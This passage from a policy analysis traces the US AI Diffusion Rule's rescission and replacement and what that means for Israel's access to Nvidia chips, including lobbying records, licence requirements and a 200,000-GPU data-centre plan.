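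Cruz, a Texas Republican, had opposed the plan since before it was published. In December 2024 he and Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, urged the Biden administration to slow down and consult the affected companies, according to Grant's *Cantwell, Cruz*. On 9 January he wrote that the rules would "crush American semiconductor leadership", the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. At a Senate hearing in May he said he had "vocally opposed this rule for months", according to MeriTalk. His objections concerned American companies and the lack of consultation with Congress. In April, seven other Republican senators asked Lutnick to withdraw the rule. Senator Roger Wicker's *Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) shows that they also wanted an alternative in place before the May deadline.

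### Did Israel and Nvidia coordinate?

No public evidence shows that Israel and Nvidia pressed Washington together. American law requires companies to report their lobbying every quarter. Nvidia's *Lobbying Report* (2025) for January to March lists the AI Diffusion Rule, by its document number, among the subjects the company raised. Finkle and Stewart Barber, a colleague who had worked in the White House during Trump's first term, lobbied both houses of Congress, the Commerce and Treasury departments, the National Security Council and two other White House offices. The report does not mention Israel and lists no foreign entity with an interest in the work.

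This is only weak evidence against coordination. The form covers foreign entities with a formal connection to the company or its lobbying, so an informal conversation between Nvidia and an Israeli official would not appear. The report also ends on 31 March, before the administration's most important discussions about the rule.

Nvidia spent more than $1.7 million on lobbying in the first half of 2025, up from $350,000 a year earlier, according to Legis1. Quiver Quantitative (2025) puts the first-quarter figure at $940,000. These sums covered energy, competition and workforce policy as well as export controls, so they do not show how much Nvidia spent fighting this rule.

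If Israel hired American lobbyists, they would generally have to register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, but Netanyahu could meet Lutnick, and Israeli diplomats could visit the Commerce Department, without any such filing. Nvidia's reports cannot show whether Israel also paid lobbyists to work on chips.

Israel and Nvidia could both make their case openly by commenting on the rule. Docket BIS-2025-0001 held 67 comments in mid-May, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Federal Register entry (2025). The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) submitted its views on 15 April. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), which represents European technology companies, also responded, objecting that the rule divided EU members by putting Poland, Portugal, Greece and the Baltic states in Tier 2. Israeli press reports on the campaign mention no submission from Israel's government or industry,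 though one of the 67 comments could have been Israeli.

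## Why was the rule dropped, and what did Israel get?

On 7 May 2025, eight days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, a Commerce Department spokeswoman announced that the administration would rescind it. She called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised "a much simpler rule". CTech's *Trump's AI chip policy shift poised to benefit Israel's tech sector* adds that officials thought the tiers were unenforceable and were considering a worldwide licensing system based on agreements between governments. They were still arguing about the details and gave no date.

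BIS followed on 13 May, two days before the deadline. It told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule and said it would formally rescind and replace it later. BIS said the rule would have stifled innovation and burdened companies. It also said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. Israeli politicians had made much the same complaint since January, although BIS did not single out Israel.

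### The pressures behind the decision

Globes credited the decision to an unusual combination of Nvidia and countries that mattered to Trump, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which felt that the rule discriminated against them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, also mentions protests from industry and US partners and allies. Neither account draws on evidence from inside the administration, so the importance of each pressure has to be inferred from the official reasons and what Washington did next.

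The spokeswoman's reasons for dropping the rule sound most like the companies' arguments. Nvidia and Oracle had both attacked it as a bureaucratic burden that would hurt American technology. But a Republican administration could also easily say this about a regulation that Biden's officials had issued in their last week. The companies had a receptive audience, but they had not yet persuaded it a few weeks before the announcement. As late as April, Trump's officials were considering a version that would have been stricter for small buyers.

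The Gulf states had large projects at stake. Globes reported that Saudi Arabia was planning a $5 billion, 1.5-gigawatt server farm that could hold hundreds of thousands of chips. The rule's country allocation would have allowed about 22,000 B200s, or twice that with an agreement. Globes also cited a Bloomberg report that Trump had already promised the UAE some relief.

Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia on 13 May, the day of the BIS announcement. The timing is weak evidence that the decision was a gift to his hosts, because the 15 May deadline would have forced a decision that week wherever he was. The Gulf states still needed licences for chips, as they had since 2023, but dropping the rule removed the ceiling on how much Washington could license.

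Washington made little use of that freedom at first. In 2025 it authorised Saudi Arabia and the UAE to buy up to 35,000 chips each, according to Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026), a Dow Jones report. If all of them were B200s, each country's chips would total about 1.26 billion TPP, which is above the basic allocation of 790 million but below the doubled one. The old rule could therefore have allowed these sales if each government had reached an agreement with Washington.

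Globes suggested that Saudi and Emirati investments in SoftBank, a Japanese investor and partner in a huge American data-centre project, may also have made Trump more responsive. It offered no evidence beyond the investments. Oracle had a more direct interest, since it was planning a $6.5 billion server farm in Malaysia, another Tier 2 country.

The best-supported explanation is that the administration wanted to use chips in bilateral deals. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had announced this in March, and after the rule was dropped, the administration approved large sales to the Gulf one country at a time. The biggest approval came on 23 November 2026, when the Commerce Department cleared 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar. Up to 200,000 will go to data centres owned by American companies and the rest to QAI, a state-owned AI company.

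The AI Diffusion Rule had also offered leverage, but it gave every Tier 2 country the same allocation and the same published route to a larger one. Individual approvals let the president decide how much each country gets and when. However, Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wrote in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (August 2026) that Washington had significantly relaxed its controls on the UAE and that it was unclear what the US had received in return.

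Israeli newspapers disagreed about what this approach would mean for Israel. CTech, the English-language site of Calcalist, expected deals between governments to favour close allies such as Israel, which the tiers had lumped in with more than 120 other countries. Globes put Israel at the bottom of Washington's priorities, while the Saudis were about to negotiate with Trump in person. Globes had the better sources on the state of the talks. In the end, Israel probably did not need a deal to get chips freely, though both newspapers had assumed it would.

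### Eighteen months on the books

BIS could stop enforcing the rule with an announcement, but removing it from the regulations required another rule in the Federal Register. That took until 19 November 2026.

The delay created an odd legal position because the AI Diffusion Rule had replaced the older licence requirement for certain Country Groups with a worldwide one. A seller shipping 5,000 H100s to an Israeli cloud company in early 2026 would have needed a licence under the published regulations, since the order was too large for the low-volume exception. In practice the seller would not have needed one, because BIS had promised not to enforce that requirement. Meanwhile, the US government kept approving sales to the Gulf, apparently treating the 2023 controls as still in force.

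Morrison Foerster notes that companies could not be sure whether parts of the rule that restated earlier BIS guidance were still valid. The most serious doubt concerned Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes a possible 18-month gap in which they may have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that these subsidiaries needed licences wherever they were, and Trump officials disputed that the gap had existed. The uncertainty had little practical effect on Israeli buyers without a Chinese parent company.

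The promised replacement never arrived in the form the Commerce Department had described. In March 2026 the administration withdrew a draft from White House review. BIS finally removed the old rule as part of *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a regulation mainly meant to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips through data centres abroad. The regulation states that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced".

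The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the new regulation, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). (An executive order now requires agencies to call AI "super intelligence".) The regulation abolishes the worldwide licence requirement and the controls on model weights. It keeps the exception for companies that develop and produce chips, and it keeps American jurisdiction over chips made abroad with US technology.

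### Does Israel need a licence now?

The new regulation almost certainly adds no licence requirement for an ordinary Israeli buyer. It adds one for five countries where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil), and Israel is not among them. Companies with headquarters in the US are exempt if the seller meets reporting requirements, so Oracle could still supply its own data centre in Malaysia.

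However, Morrison Foerster explains that BIS also restored the earlier requirement for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Israel, a D:4 country, had escaped that requirement only because members of A:5 and A:6 were exempt. BIS was still using this formula shortly before the AI Diffusion Rule. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* gives the wording "D:1, D:4, or D:5 minus A:5 or A:6" for a temporary licence covering certain supply-chain work.

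If BIS had restored the requirement without the exemption, Israel would have become a sixth country with a new licence requirement, but BIS describes only five. Its summary also does not mention any change to Israel's groups. The sales announced that month also suggest that Israel did not need a licence. The Commerce Department announced its approval of Qatar's chips, but when Nvidia announced a very large Israeli project a week later, it did not mention any government approval. Israel is probably back where it was in December 2024, with no licence requirement and no limit on quantity.

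This matters to Israel's chip designers as well as its data centres. When a factory makes an advanced processor for a designer that BIS has not approved, BIS presumes the product is a restricted AI chip unless the factory can show otherwise. The November regulation leaves fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the designer is in a country that needs a licence for AI chips. An Israeli start-up that has its processors made in Taiwan should therefore still have options that a Singaporean competitor has lost.

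Israel's access comes with conditions. Buyers with a parent company in China, Macau or an arms-embargoed country still need a licence. The new regulation also restricts what data-centre owners can do with their chips. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. An Israeli data centre could therefore rent its chips to a Chinese company that was not allowed to buy them.

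A licence is now required if the people handling the chips know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s or 330 B200s) to companies based in those countries. An Israeli cloud company that rents 200 B200s to a Chinese customer stays below the threshold, but if it rents the same customer another 200 at a second site that works as one system with the first, the total of 14.4 million TPP exceeds it. BIS decides licence applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those in online shops. Data centres that already provided this much computing power have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

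The Commerce Secretary can also add countries to the list of five after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS warns that it may downgrade countries that tolerate evasion, or restrict imports from them. Israel could therefore still lose its access to chips over its dealings with China, the main subject of its earlier talks with Washington.

### Pax Silica and the UAE's promotion

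Israel eventually signed an agreement with the US on protecting technology as a founding member of Pax Silica, a US-led coalition for securing the supply chains behind AI. On 15 November 2026 it signed the coalition's San Francisco Declaration, which provides for joint working groups on protecting critical technology and infrastructure, according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (2026). One of its main aims is to stop sensitive knowledge from leaking, which Washington had also sought from Israel in the Trusted Technologies talks of 2022 and again in 2025.

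The declaration does not appear to have given any signatory easier access to chips. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists officials from ten countries as signatories: the US, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the UK. BIS announced the new licence requirement for Singapore on the day of the signing, and Qatar still needed Washington's approval for its chips eight days later. Israel's exemption dates from 2023, before the coalition existed. Membership may help Israel keep the exemption, since the working groups give Israeli officials a regular place to answer American concerns about leaks.

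The UAE gained more in formal status than Israel did. In 2024 it had worse access to chips than Israel, but in July 2026 the US moved it to Country Group A:5, which ranks above A:6, where Israel appears to have stayed.

The difference in rank should matter little for AI chips, because the 2023 exemption covered both groups. The promotion was valuable to the UAE because it had been in neither. Moving Israel to A:5 would mainly make it easier to import other controlled goods, and would answer Israeli politicians' complaint about the country's standing under Tier 2.

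### Nvidia's 200,000 chips

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia (2026) announced that four partners would install more than 200,000 of its Blackwell and Rubin GPUs in Israel, in phases through 2030. Rubin is the generation after Blackwell. The partners, Crusoe, Highrise AI, Nebius and SDS AI, all rent out computing power. Nvidia said construction was already under way.

Globes' *Nvidia to fuel massive AI infrastructure expansion in Israel* (2026) cites estimates that the deals are worth $25 billion to $30 billion and that half of the chips will go to SDS by 2029. SDS belongs to Yossi Sheinfeld. In January 2025, Globes had named only one private company as interested in building an AI server farm, Sheinfeld Engineering.

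Nvidia did not give the total in TPP or say how many chips of each type it would supply. The totals in the table use the B200's 36,000 TPP for every chip. Rubin chips are faster, so the real totals are probably higher.

| Part of the plan | Chips | TPP if all were B200s | Compared with the old allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDS, Rubin deliveries in 2027 | 30,240 | 1.09 billion | 1.4 times |
| SDS, estimated total by 2029 | 100,000 | 3.6 billion | 4.6 times |
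| Whole plan by 2030 | 200,000 | 7.2 billion | 9.1 times |

Globes gives a slightly different breakdown, with more than 150,000 Blackwell and Rubin processors and tens of thousands of CPUs. Even 150,000 B200s would total 5.4 billion TPP, nearly seven times the old allocation.

The comparison makes the rule look more restrictive than it would have been, because the allocation covered only 2025 to 2027 and most of the chips will probably arrive later. Nobody knows what limits BIS would have set for 2028 to 2030. Of the deliveries for which Globes gives dates, only SDS's 30,240 Rubin chips clearly fall within the 2025 to 2027 period, and they would have been enough to exceed the basic allocation.

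They might still have been legal if SDS had become a national validated end user, with a separate ceiling of 5.06 billion TPP by the end of 2027. The 2027 delivery and the 4,000 Blackwell processors SDS already has at one site would together have fitted under that ceiling if BIS had counted each Rubin as less than about four and a half B200s.

The other three companies are Crusoe, Nebius and Highrise, which are American, Dutch and Canadian, according to Globes. All three countries were in Tier 1, so the companies could have applied for universal status. But under the 7% limit, a company with 30,000 chips in Israel would have needed about 430,000 of the same kind worldwide. That was easy for Amazon or Microsoft but much harder for a smaller cloud company, so national status would probably have suited these three better. All four companies would have needed BIS approval, and perhaps an agreement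 between the two governments. Without the rule, they could sign contracts with Nvidia and start building.

Globes also estimates that the plan will increase the number of GPUs devoted to AI in Israel about twentyfold, which implies that the country had around 10,000 at the end of 2026. Even if Israelis had bought all of these since January 2025, and all were B200s, the purchases would have used 360 million TPP, less than half of the allocation. The cap would probably not have blocked any Israeli purchase in its first two years. It would have started to matter in 2027, when SDS expects to receive its Rubin chips.

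By then, electricity may be the tighter limit. Globes estimates that the whole plan needs 450 to 500 megawatts. Israel's electricity regulator stopped issuing licences to data-centre developers in July 2026 and had not resumed when Nvidia made its announcement. SDS has asked for grid connections at four sites, but Globes expects only one or two to be built.
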